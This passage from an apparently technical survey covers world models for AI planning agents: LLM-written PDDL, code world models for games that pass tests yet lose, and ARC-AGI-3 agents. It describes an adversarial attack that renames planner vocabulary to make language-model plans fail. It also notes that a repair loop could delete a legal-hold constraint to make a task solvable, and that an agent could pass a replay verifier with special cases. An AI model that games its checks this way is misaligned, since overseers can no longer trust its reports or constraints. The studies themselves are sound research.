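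All these guarantees assume that the rules stay the same. If only the mix of problems changes, SAM's plans still work, but the planner may fail to find one more often than the bound allows. If the rules change, the plans can fail. Suppose that in July the office starts locking its disk at weekends. The Saturday trace from earlier in the year has already removed the weekday precondition, and later traces of successful weekday deletions will not restore it.

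SAM also assumes that facts change only because of the recorded actions. But the day of the week changes on its own, so if a backup begins just before midnight on a Friday and ends on Saturday, SAM will list the change from weekday to weekend as an effect of backing up a file. To catch such errors, an overseer would need to know when each trace was recorded and what else was happening at the time.

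## PDDL written by language models

Many of the programs in the previous section needed a person to supply the predicates, and all of them needed recorded actions. A language model can draft PDDL from a few paragraphs of English and invent the predicates itself, but someone still has to check whether the PDDL matches the meaning of the text.

### From a request to a plan

In the usual pipeline, a language model translates text into a PDDL file, and a validator or planner tries to read it. If that fails, the language model receives the error messages and edits the file. Once the file is readable, the planner searches for a plan. In many systems, a failed search also leads to another round of edits.

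*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used an early version without the repairs. A person wrote the domain model in advance, and GPT-4 wrote only the problem file, which lists the objects, initial state and goal. In one attempt at a puzzle with five stacked blocks, GPT-4 used a made-up predicate and omitted the fact that the bottom block was on the table. Once the prompt included a worked example from the same domain, the planner could solve the resulting file. The pipeline was tested on 20 problems in each of seven domains, and without such an example it solved none of them. With one, it solved 90 per cent of the block-stacking problems, compared with 30 per cent when GPT-4 planned by itself, but still none of the floor-painting problems.

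In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write action models for 41 actions in three domains. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time, adding any new predicates to a shared list. It then went through all the actions again with the complete list, because a predicate invented for one action can reveal a missing precondition in another. For example, the action for opening furniture introduces a predicate for whether a cupboard is open, and the action for taking something out of the cupboard needs that predicate as a precondition.

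The validator VAL found syntax errors in these PDDL models, and people checked an English translation for factual errors, such as missing effects. GPT-4 used this feedback to correct all the errors, and the corrected models were good enough to solve 48 planning tasks. Guan and colleagues argue that correcting a model once at the start takes people less time than correcting every plan.

### Four levels of success

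A generated file can succeed at four levels. It may parse, meaning a program can read it as PDDL. A planner may be able to use it to find a plan. It may be equivalent to a reference version that someone has checked, and it may describe the world accurately.

Suppose the office's records manager writes: "The minutes and the contract are on the disk, and the contract is on hold. Back up both files and take the minutes off the disk." A language model that has the office's domain model might produce this:

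```
(:objects minutes contract - file)
(:init (on-disk minutes) (on-disk contract)
       (on-hold contract))
(:goal (and (backed-up minutes)
            (not (on-disk minutes))))
```

The file parses, and the planner finds the plan `back-up(minutes)`, `delete(minutes)`, which VAL would accept. But the goal omits the contract's backup, so the planner solves a different problem from the one the manager described. The file passes the first two levels and fails the third. Adding `(backed-up contract)` to the goal would fix that, but the file could still fail the fourth level if, for instance, a lawyer had put the minutes on hold that morning without telling the manager.

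### Planetarium's gap between solvable and correct

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models fail at the third level. Its benchmark has 145,918 planning problems in English, each with a correct PDDL version, from three domains about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles. The language model receives the domain model and writes the problem file.

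Two files can state the same goal differently, so comparing their text would not work. In the office, "the minutes are off the disk" and "the minutes are off the disk and have a backup" are the same goal if the minutes start on the disk, since the agent can't delete them without a backup. Planetarium's checker therefore adds to each goal every fact that must be true once the goal is reached. It then turns both files into graphs of objects and facts and tests whether the graphs match.

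Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 per cent parsed and 94.4 per cent were solvable, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. Checking only for solvability would have let through almost three wrong files for each correct one.

In 2024, Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Gemma 2. The highest score was 34.2 per cent, from a Gemma 2 model with extra training on the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) still cites the range from 24.8 to 34.2 per cent as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe, but these 2024 results are weak evidence about current models.

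Object types also account for a large part of the gap. Two of the domain models did not use types, but the language models kept adding them, probably because versions of these domains in their training data use them. Scores rose considerably when the checker ignored types. A file with these types is wrong for the given domain model, but the language model may still have interpreted the request correctly.

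### What newer systems reach

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe *NL-PDDL-Bench* in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. This benchmark also tests problem files, and has about 460,000 solvable problems in 13 domains. They tested several small language models with and without fine-tuning (extra training on the benchmark's own examples) and with up to five rounds of repair.

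In one example, the generated file for a delivery problem omits a road. The file parses, but the truck cannot move, so the planner finds no plan. The planner's report points to the missing road, and the language model adds it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of parseable files that a planner could solve was 9.7 per cent at first, 80.1 per cent after fine-tuning and 80.7 per cent with repairs as well, so nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning. For GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning lowered the share from 37.5 to 29.7 per cent, and repairs only brought it back to 37.6 per cent.

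Every test problem in this benchmark has a solution, so "no plan" always indicates an error. In the office, "no plan" may be the right answer. If the manager asks to take the contract off the disk, a correct file has no plan because the contract is on hold. A repair loop that treats this as an error could make the file solvable by deleting one line, `(on-hold contract)`, just as it adds a missing road. Repair loops therefore need test cases that should stay unsolvable.

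In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. A language model must write both the domain model and the problem file from a text that describes the situation and names the actions but does not list predicates, preconditions or effects. Like a coding agent, PDDLCoder chooses its next step, whereas earlier systems followed a fixed sequence. It can edit files, run VAL or a planner, or call a second agent that compares the plan with the original text without seeing the PDDL.

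Laule and colleagues ran the resulting plans in a simulator on 106 problems from four domains. The table compares PDDLCoder with two earlier systems that they adapted. All three used the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| Outcome | PDDLCoder | NL2Plan | VML_PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL does not parse | 0 | 34 | 52 |
| No plan found | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Plan fails in the simulator | 9 | 19 | 13 |
| Plan works | 95 (89.6%) | 48 (45.3%) | 37 (34.9%) |

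When DeepSeek v4 Flash planned directly from the text, it solved 74.5 per cent of the problems, more than either of the earlier systems. But it solved none with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest. Each system attempted each problem only once. PDDLCoder's score also depended heavily on the language model. It solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31B and none with Llama 4 Scout.

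A working plan is weaker evidence than equivalence to a reference model. In one of the four domains, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, and the text doesn't say that the arm cannot take a ring from underneath another. If the generated model omits this rule, its plan will still work whenever no ring is in the way. The simulator also runs on a reference model, so the test does not reach the fourth level.

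*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared generated domain models directly with reference models. It uses one agent to search the web for details missing from the text and another to write the model. Two more agents test the model. One writes unit tests, which are short programs that each check one expected behaviour, and the other tries tasks in the model to look for problems such as unreachable goals.

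The test set was Text2World, a benchmark of 103 domains, and the language model was GPT-4.1-mini. Precondition scores are F1 scores, which penalize missing and extra items.

| Method | Domain models that parse | Precondition score |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 45.5% | 33.9 |
| Text2World's method, up to three corrections | 78.2% | 49.3 |
| Agent2World | 93.1% | 63.7 |

Agent2World's precondition score may be higher mainly because more of its models parse. The scores are consistent with counting an unparseable model as zero. If Hu and colleagues scored them this way, the models that parsed averaged about 68 for Agent2World and 75 for a single attempt (63.7 ÷ 0.931 and 33.9 ÷ 0.455). The single attempts probably parsed mostly on easier domains, so Agent2World's lower average doesn't mean that testing made the preconditions worse, though there is no clear sign that it improved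 them.

This would not be surprising, because the testing agents work from the same description as the agent that writes the model. If the description leaves out a rule, the tests will probably leave it out too. The Remote Agent's developers faced a similar risk when one team wrote both the model and the requirements for checking it.

### Who supplies what the text leaves out

A program generated the text in NL-PDDL-Bench by putting each fact in the PDDL into words, so the text leaves nothing out. Few people would describe their office so thoroughly, and long descriptions also cause problems. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that language models translated goals much less accurately when the problem file listed many initial facts.

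The language model can fill some of the gaps with knowledge from its training. In an example from Guan and colleagues, an action is described only as letting a robot heat food in a microwave, and GPT-4 has to work out the preconditions from general knowledge. This is less reliable when a domain is unusual. For instance, a robot with only one arm faces restrictions that people do not, and the developer has to state these in the text.

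A web search, as in Agent2World, can supply published facts. It could establish what a legal hold is, but someone at this office has to report that its backup is a live mirror of its disk.

PDDL written by a language model doesn't show which facts the manager stated and which the model added. Suppose the manager writes only that the agent may delete files that have a backup, and the model adds a precondition that the file be at least seven years old. Many firms have such a rule, so a reviewer may assume this one does too. A misspelled predicate would stop the planner immediately, but the invented rule only blocks some deletions. A missing rule about holds is even harder to notice, because it blocks nothing and the reviewer has no line to question.

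The added object types in Planetarium show that training can also override the prompt. Planetarium's reference file exposed the mistake, but an office that needs a new model has no such file.

Generating several versions of a domain model could help reviewers notice missing constraints. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of about 80 works, criticizes current methods for producing only one domain model, which may miss some of the constraints people want. If one version forbids deleting files on hold and another does not, a reviewer knows to ask about holds. But versions from the same language model may all omit the same constraint. Recording which sentence of the source text supports each line of PDDL would also help, because reviewers could start with the lines that have no support.

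### Planning without a planner

If language models can plan well by themselves, there is less reason to generate PDDL for a planner. The strongest ones now match specialized planners on some benchmarks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 problems in eight domains from a planning competition. They later extended the study to newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the problems, GPT-5 solved 205, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. The best of three conventional planners solved 234, with 30 minutes for each problem.

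Results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, compared with 31 for the best planner, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where the best planner solved 34. The language models also used far more computing power.

In this study, language models did the search, but a symbolic model was still necessary. Corrêa and colleagues gave the language models each problem in PDDL and used VAL to discard invalid plans.

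Whether an external planner helps depends on the language model. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, using four sets of problems from PlanBench, a standard benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved 7 to 49 per cent of each set directly, and 90 to 100 per cent by writing PDDL for a planner. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 98 per cent either way. On a trip-planning task, which is more like scheduling, PDDL did not help either model, and GPT-5.4 solved at most about 5 per cent with either method.

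Language models do worse at recognizing that a task is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four of them on tasks in plain English, some of which had no solution. The best combination of model and prompting solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a whole plan. No combination solved more than 40 per cent when acting step by step, where a single inapplicable action ended the attempt. The systems recognized fewer than 10 per cent of the impossible tasks. Some of the models were older, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer ones may do better. An office agent needs this ability when someone asks it to delete the contract. With the original office model, a planner can establish that no plan exists by checking all six states it can reach.

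### Misleading names

Predicate names don't affect a planner, which would find the same plans if someone replaced `on-hold` with `xq7` throughout the office's files. Language models, however, use the names as clues. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the predicates in block-stacking problems and left everything else unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with the original names to 40 per cent when every predicate had been renamed. The language model answered every time, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

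The strongest models are less sensitive to meaningless names. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, the number of problems solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5. Gemini's reasoning showed that it had recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so it may have relied on prior knowledge of them. But it solved only seven fewer problems across the four domains it did not recognize.

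Names chosen to mislead do much more damage. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (November 2026), Obadinma and Zhu reported that such names can cut planning performance by over 70 per cent. They trained a small language model to rename the actions, predicates and objects in a task, and rewarded it when another language model's plan failed. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution.

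The table gives some of DeepSeek-R1's success rates. In the first two tasks, an agent moves around a grid to unlock a door or reach an object.

| Task and method | Original names | Random words | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, planning directly | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, writing a formal problem for a solver | 98% | 93% | 3% |
| Reach an object, planning directly | 97% | 94% | 29% |
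| Reach an object, acting step by step with feedback | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Stack blocks, planning directly | 89% | 56% | 33% |

Using a solver did not protect against misleading names, because a language model still had to write the formal problem. With misleading names, acting step by step with feedback instead of planning directly raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 29 to 92 per cent for reaching an object and from 14 to 53 per cent for unlocking a door, but lowered it from 33 to 16 per cent for stacking blocks. Obadinma and Zhu used language models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and did not test whether newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro resist misleading names as well as they resist random ones.

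Misleading names also arise without an attacker. An office's document system might mark legal holds in a field called `expired`, left over from an earlier use. A language model that writes a `delete` action from the system's documentation could easily treat files marked `expired` as the safest to delete.

Obadinma and Zhu prompted DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the misleading names meant. It got most of the meanings right, and it planned well once the inferred meanings replaced the misleading names. An office could add the same step before generating any PDDL and have someone who knows the document system check the list of meanings.

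## Game rules written as programs: when a tested model still loses

A language model can also write a world model as an ordinary program, which researchers call a code world model. Python handles dice, hidden cards and complicated scoring more easily than PDDL does. Much of the research has used games because the experimenters also have the true rules as a program, so they can measure how often a model is wrong and how many losses its errors cause.

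### How a planner plays with a code world model

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and the records of five games played with random legal moves. Gemini then wrote a Python program with these functions:

| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Legal actions | The moves a player may make in a given state |
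| Transition | The state after a move, and whether the game is over |
| Reward | Each player's score |
| Chance | The probabilities of dice rolls and card draws |
| Observation | What each player can see |

The first function serves as the preconditions and the second as the effects. For games with hidden cards, Gemini also wrote an inference function, which takes what a player has seen and returns a possible history of the game.

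A planner chose the moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it used the program to simulate 1,000 continuations from the current position, simulating moves more often if they had done well in earlier simulations.

The acceptance test required the program to correctly predict the next state, legal moves, observations and rewards for every move in the recorded games. If it failed, Gemini received the error and revised the program until every prediction was right or it had used all 500 attempts. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) had already used a similar standard, counting a program as correct if it reproduced every recorded transition.

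Lehrach and colleagues tried ten games. In the five without hidden information, the programs passed the test and then correctly predicted at least 99.9 per cent of 10,000 new transitions from a mixture of random and tree-search play. The main failure was gin rummy, which has several stages of scoring. After 500 attempts, the programs still got about a quarter of new transitions wrong.

The planner matched or beat Gemini choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games. Some of these wins are weak evidence of how well the planner plays. For example, Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon because it made illegal moves or failed to produce a valid one.

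A better comparison is with the same planner using the true rules. In backgammon, the programs predicted 99.93 per cent of new transitions correctly, yet the planner using them lost more than 90 per cent of its games to the one using the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as similarly good in every game and do not discuss this result, so it is unclear whether the rare prediction errors caused the losses.

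### When random games are a good enough test

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) examined whether a program that passes such a test is good enough to plan with. Language models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote the programs, and the same sample of about 40 random games provided both the examples and the acceptance test.

In the first experiments, the wrong programs failed the test, and the programs that passed were also right about almost every state the planner visited. The experiments used three games: tic-tac-toe on a larger board, an abstract game called Trike, and army5x5a, a small chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues' study. Two language models each wrote five programs per game, and 23 of the 30 programs passed.

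Ordinary tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable states, few enough to check every one. A program that had passed the random test made no error that could affect play in any of them.

In these games, random players reach most of the situations that matter to good players, so testing with random play reveals when a program is wrong. Aguilar Martín then tried adding rules to Connect Four and army5x5a, looking for one that strongly affected skilled play but seldom came up in random play. Among the six rules in this first search, every rule that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12 per cent of random games.

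### One missing rule

Random and skilled play differ more in army5x5a. Each player has infantry, cavalry and a general on a board of 25 squares, and wins by capturing the other's general. The game is a draw if neither has done so after 100 moves. Random players reached that limit in 3 per cent of games, compared with 43 per cent when both sides used tree search.

Aguilar Martín changed the rule for games that reach the limit, so that the player with more pieces wins. In simplified form, the scoring function becomes:

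```
def returns(state):
    if general_captured(state):
        return win_for(capturer(state))
    # the game has reached the move limit
    if pieces(state, 1) > pieces(state, 2):
        return win_for(1)
    if pieces(state, 2) > pieces(state, 1):
        return win_for(2)
    return draw
```

The new rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5 per cent. Aguilar Martín says it decides about half of skilled games. That is hard to reconcile with the 43 per cent that reached the limit, but the rule clearly matters far more in skilled play than in random play.

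Suppose the program lacks the two comparisons of pieces and returns a draw. It still scores 100 per cent on the acceptance test if the rule decided none of the sampled games. It also agrees with the true rules on at least 98 per cent of the states the planner reaches in its search, because positions at the limit with unequal pieces make up less than 1 per cent of those states.

To measure the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín had a planner without the rule play 2,400 games against the same planner with the full rules. In another 2,400 games, both sides had the full rules. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner without the rule scored 0.404, and its counterpart in the second set scored 0.495. The difference is 0.091 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117). The planner without the rule predicts a draw at the limit even when it is a piece behind, so nothing in its rules favours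 avoiding that position.

The program in that comparison was written by hand so that only one rule differed. In a second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from English rules that left out the new rule. Nine passed the test, and none of their sampled games had been decided by the missing rule. Ten programs were tested on samples that included such a game, and all ten failed. The nine that passed scored 0.345 on average, worse than the hand-written program, perhaps because they had other faults as well. When the model was given the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

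### How likely a test is to miss a rule

Let r be the probability that a rule affects a random game in a way that the test would notice. Aguilar Martín calls r the rule's "rarity", although a higher value means a more common rule. One game fails to reveal the rule with probability 1 − r. If the test consists of N independent games, they all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. A program without the rule then passes and lowers the planner's win rate by the play cost, which gives the expected harm:

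danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5 per cent, the results are:

| Random games in the test | Chance of missing the rule | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

A hundred games are therefore a fairly good test of this rule. But a rule that affects one random game in a thousand has about a 90 per cent chance of affecting none of the 100 (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 3,000 games.

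The second factor in the formula is proved, assuming the games are independent. The play cost is measured, and it depends on the game, the planner and the opponent. Aguilar Martín proves that it cannot exceed the share of games in which the planner's search consults the faulty part of the model.

Testing again after each revision can make a false pass more likely. In one set of runs, GPT-5.4-mini revised its program up to six times, and each version was tested on a fresh sample of 120 random games. The chance that one sample misses the rule is about 4.6 per cent, but the chance that at least one of seven does is about 28 per cent (1 − 0.954⁷). Six of the 20 programs passed without containing the rule.

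The office could face the same problem. Suppose its backup service silently skips very large files, which make up one file in a thousand, and the model's `back-up` action omits this exception. A test on 100 randomly chosen files would probably find no error. But if the manager asks the agent to free as much space as possible with the fewest deletions, the planner will choose the largest files first, which have no backup. The Remote Agent's pairwise tests included unusual values on purpose, whereas a random sample includes them only in proportion to how common they are.

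The disk allows the deletion, so r is zero for the missing rule about legal holds, and no number of such tests would reveal the omission.

### More examples did not supply the rule

If a test does show that a rule is missing, a developer might give the language model examples of it. Aguilar Martín tried this in several ways. In one, the language models received 54 transitions from real play in which the missing rule applied, and had 12 rounds to revise their programs. Neither the smaller nor the larger model added the rule. Artificial positions made things worse, and the larger model's program ended up predicting only 0.4 per cent of the test transitions correctly. When the English rules included the missing sentence, the smaller model wrote a correct program at the first attempt.

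Each of these attempts used a single program per language model, but a larger experiment had the same result. The language models wrote 120 programs from the incomplete rules, with initial samples of 40 to 200 games, and none contained the missing rule.

Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages had been cut short, so the language models had almost never seen the correct result of a game that the rule decided. After correcting the messages, Aguilar Martín ran 12 more attempts. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, although nine got nearly everything else right.

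A few trials with other language models had the same outcome. In one, Claude Sonnet noticed the conflicting examples but reasoned that a draw at the limit "already matched the specification".

Following the written rules is sometimes correct. If the office's records include one mistaken deletion of a file on hold, a language model that follows the written rules will correctly keep the ban on deleting such files, whereas SAM will drop it. When the rules and records disagree, someone has to check which is wrong.

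In other cases, the examples do not contain enough information. In an experiment from *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a language model wrote programs from 1,000 random transitions in a simulated software project, without written rules. Its programs got 43 per cent of the test cases right, and larger models did no better. When the model had the rules, its programs got 100 per cent right. One rule linked the number of new bugs to the project's accumulated "debt", but random actions seldom built up enough debt to show how the two were related.

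Choosing which actions to try helped identify the rules. A program started with 108 candidate versions of the rules and picked actions for which the remaining candidates predicted different results. It identified the right version after 11.2 transitions on average. Random actions never singled out the right version for two of the five rules tested. The right version was on the program's list from the start, an advantage that a developer may not have.

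### Beacon: no errors in the test, and every game lost

In games with hidden information, the function that infers what a player cannot see can also be wrong. Aguilar Martín built a small game, Beacon, to show how badly a test can miss such an error.

Two players each have a secret type, 0 or 1. They take turns, and on each turn only one of two moves is safe. The safe move depends on the player's type and on how many moves that player has made. A player who makes an unsafe move loses immediately. After eight safe moves each, the players guess each other's type, and a player wins by being the only one to guess correctly.

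A competent player always survives, because players know their own type. Opponents' moves also reveal their type, so two competent players both guess correctly and draw. Two random players both survive with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or once in 65,536 games.

Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that is correct until the final round and then returns the wrong type. In 2,000 random games, 8,156 comparisons with the correct function found no mismatch, because none of the games reached the final round. A test of this size would miss the error about 97 per cent of the time. A planner using the faulty function lost all 1,200 games against one using the correct function. When both planners used the correct function, all 1,200 games were draws.

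Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules. This game reached the final round, and the test found four mismatches in 8,190 comparisons. The function failed because the test requires a perfect score. It would have passed at a threshold of 99.9 per cent.

A systematic search of the game also found the error after examining only 17 states. Beacon suits this unusually well because every unsafe move ends the game, which leaves only one path to follow. In most games, the number of paths grows much too fast for a systematic search.

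If a function is fixed before the test and makes no error in N sampled games, then with 95 per cent confidence its errors affect at most about 3/N of games of the kind sampled. For 2,000 random games, that limit is 0.15 per cent. Beacon's error is well within it, affecting one random game in 65,536, but it affects every game between competent players. If the planner with the true rules had played 1,000 of the 2,000 games, a perfect score would have meant, with the same confidence, that errors affect at most about 0.3 per cent of that planner's games.

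A test also misses errors in any function it doesn't call. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a program for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. The English rules did not say which square was hidden. The program predicted every move correctly, so it scored 100 per cent on the usual test. That test never called the program's observation function, which was right only 2 per cent of the time.

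### Who can supply the skilled games

The planner that exposed Beacon's error used the game's true rules. A developer who already has those rules as a program may not need a language model to write another program, except to speed up the search or to study the method.

A developer who doesn't have the true rules can test a new model by letting the planner use it, carrying out the plans somewhere safe and comparing the results with the predictions. For example, an office could run the agent's plans on a copy of its disk, which would show that the largest files had no backup. However, a faulty model may lead the planner to avoid the situations that would expose its faults. SAM's mistaken weekday requirement could persist for this reason. To avoid this problem, Aguilar Martín did not let the model under test choose the games.

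In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an agent writes a model of an unfamiliar game while playing it. Such an agent can check the model only against what it has already observed.

Aguilar Martín's results come from small games, and one family of language models wrote almost all the programs. Aguilar Martín chose the missing rule because random play seldom reveals it, and inserted the error in Beacon by hand. The experiments show that a model can pass its tests perfectly and still lose, but not how often developers should expect this.

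### The same problem outside board games

In one study of simulated robots, an error of this kind arose without anyone deliberately introducing it. In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) had language models propose several possible laws of motion as programs. An optimizer fitted each program's constants to recorded movements, and the planner used the program with the smallest error on other recordings.

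For a two-link arm, two runs produced the same law with nearly identical constants, but only one program limited how far the elbow could bend. The recordings seldom reached that limit, so the two programs had almost the same prediction error. Removing the limit from the program that had it cut planning success to 82.8 per cent, because the planner chose angles that the real arm could not reach. Adding the limit to the other program raised success to the level of a planner using the simulator itself.

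Bai and Xiong also had a language model write general routines for physical events and test them on artificial scenes. A routine for walls passed its tests, but its constants still had to be fitted to the recordings. Only 21 of the 892 recorded transitions involved contact with a wall. In the resulting models, the robot could pass through walls.

In a task about pushing a T-shaped block, a change in scoring improved planning without more data. One face of the block received 87 per cent of the recorded contacts, so the average error mostly measured pushes on that face and hardly reflected pushes on the side faces, which rotate the block. Choosing programs by this average gave 45.9 per cent success in planning. Weighting every face equally raised success to 80.0 per cent. An office could similarly report a model's accuracy separately for very large files, shared files and files on hold, although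 someone would have to think of these categories first.

Better predictions can even come with worse decisions. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that predict the text an agent will see next in seven environments, including household tasks and online shopping. A revised program replaced the old one only if it predicted better on records kept apart from the examples. An agent that used these programs to look one step ahead succeeded in 76.4 per cent of tasks on average. A second version that also remembered exact wording from earlier records predicted the text more accurately but was less useful for choosing actions.

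Much of the text in these environments, such as item numbers and stock phrases, is the same whatever the agent does. A program can improve its score by predicting these details correctly, but an agent choosing between two actions needs a prediction of how their results differ. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict text, reports that researchers have begun to measure whether a model stays consistent over many steps and helps an agent succeed, in addition to its single-step accuracy.

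## ARC-AGI-3: do capable agents need an explicit model?

In most of the previous section's experiments, the language model started from a written description of the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, gives an agent neither the rules of a game nor its goal. Agents that write a world model while they play have scored very well on it, but so have agents that do not.

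### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words or numbers, so the player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

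An agent's score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. The agent scores (h/a)² for a level, where h is the baseline and a is the number of actions it used. An agent that uses twice the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that uses ten times the baseline scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions, so an agent can improve its score by trying actions in a model first.

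Anyone can play 25 of the games, and the Foundation keeps the other 110 hidden for testing. The public games are easier, and developers can tune their agents to them, so the Foundation does not accept scores on them as a measure of progress.

At first, language models that simply chose their own moves scored below 1 per cent on hidden games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs and found that the models usually noticed an action's effect but did not work out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to paint the required pattern. In another, it finished the first level with a wrong theory about clicking, then failed the second because it kept that theory.

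### An agent that writes and tests its theory

Sergey Rodionov's first agent, from May 2026, is described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*. It had to write its theory as a program and test it. The agent maintained Python code that predicted the effect of each action, translated between the screen and the model's state, and searched for a way to complete the level.

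After each change to the code, the agent is supposed to run a replay verifier, which feeds the recorded actions into the model and compares the predicted screens with the ones the game showed. Suppose the agent pressed "right" ten times and a block moved every time except once, when it was next to a wall. A model that moves the block on every press fails at that step, so the agent has to revise it. The agent could pass by adding an exception for that one screen, but that would not help on the next level, so it also receives prompts to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules.

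The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, scoring 58 per cent, and eight with GPT-5.4, scoring 41 per cent. These scores do not show that the world model helped, because the agent could also run code, keep files and work on a game for many hours.

### Four versions of the agent

In July 2026, Rodionov published a comparison of four versions of the agent:

- The textual version describes its model of the game in English.
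- The executable version also maintains a program and a planner, in whatever form it likes.
- The simplification version also receives prompts to simplify them.
- The verification version also has templates with a fixed structure and the replay verifier, which its prompt tells it to run after every change.

All four can write and run code, but the textual version does not have to keep a working model of the game.

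Each version played each public game once with each of two language models at each of two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives average scores in per cent. The figures in brackets give computing use, which Rodionov measures in millions of tokens weighted by price.

| Language model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
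|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

The verification version came first in all four rows. If the four versions were equally good, the chance of the same one coming first every time would be about 1 in 64 (4 × (1/4)⁴), so its lead is probably not due to chance.

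The size of the lead is much less certain, because one game can change an average by up to four points. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification version got stuck in one game and scored 4.8 per cent there, while the textual version scored 90.6. If it had matched that score, its average would have been 3.4 points higher, twice its lead over the simplification version. It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from replaying old observations, since the verification version also had the templates and other tools.

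Maintaining a program without these additions did not clearly help. The executable version scored higher than the textual version in only one row. Writing a simulator may have taken effort away from playing the game.

The language model and its effort setting often mattered more than the version. The average score across the four versions rose from 34 per cent in the first row to 73 per cent in the last, while the best and worst versions within a row differed by 5 to 14 points. The verification version used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computing as the textual one.

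### A stronger language model without a program

Rodionov then updated the textual and verification versions and ran them with a newer language model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Version and effort | Score | Unfinished levels, out of 183 | Actions | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, extra high | 92.3% | 5 | not comparable | 32 |
| Verification, extra high | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Textual, maximum | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
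| Verification, maximum | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

The human baselines for all the levels total 17,135 actions. At maximum effort, the textual version finished every level with 41 per cent fewer actions, so the agent did not need to maintain a program to play efficiently. Verification still helped, since the version with verification finished every level at the lower effort setting too. At maximum effort, it used 23 per cent fewer actions than the textual version but more than three times as much computing.

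The textual version still kept a written model, in English, which most people would find easier to read than Python. But a planner cannot search an English description, and a verifier cannot replay one, so an overseer would have to read it and judge whether it fits the evidence.

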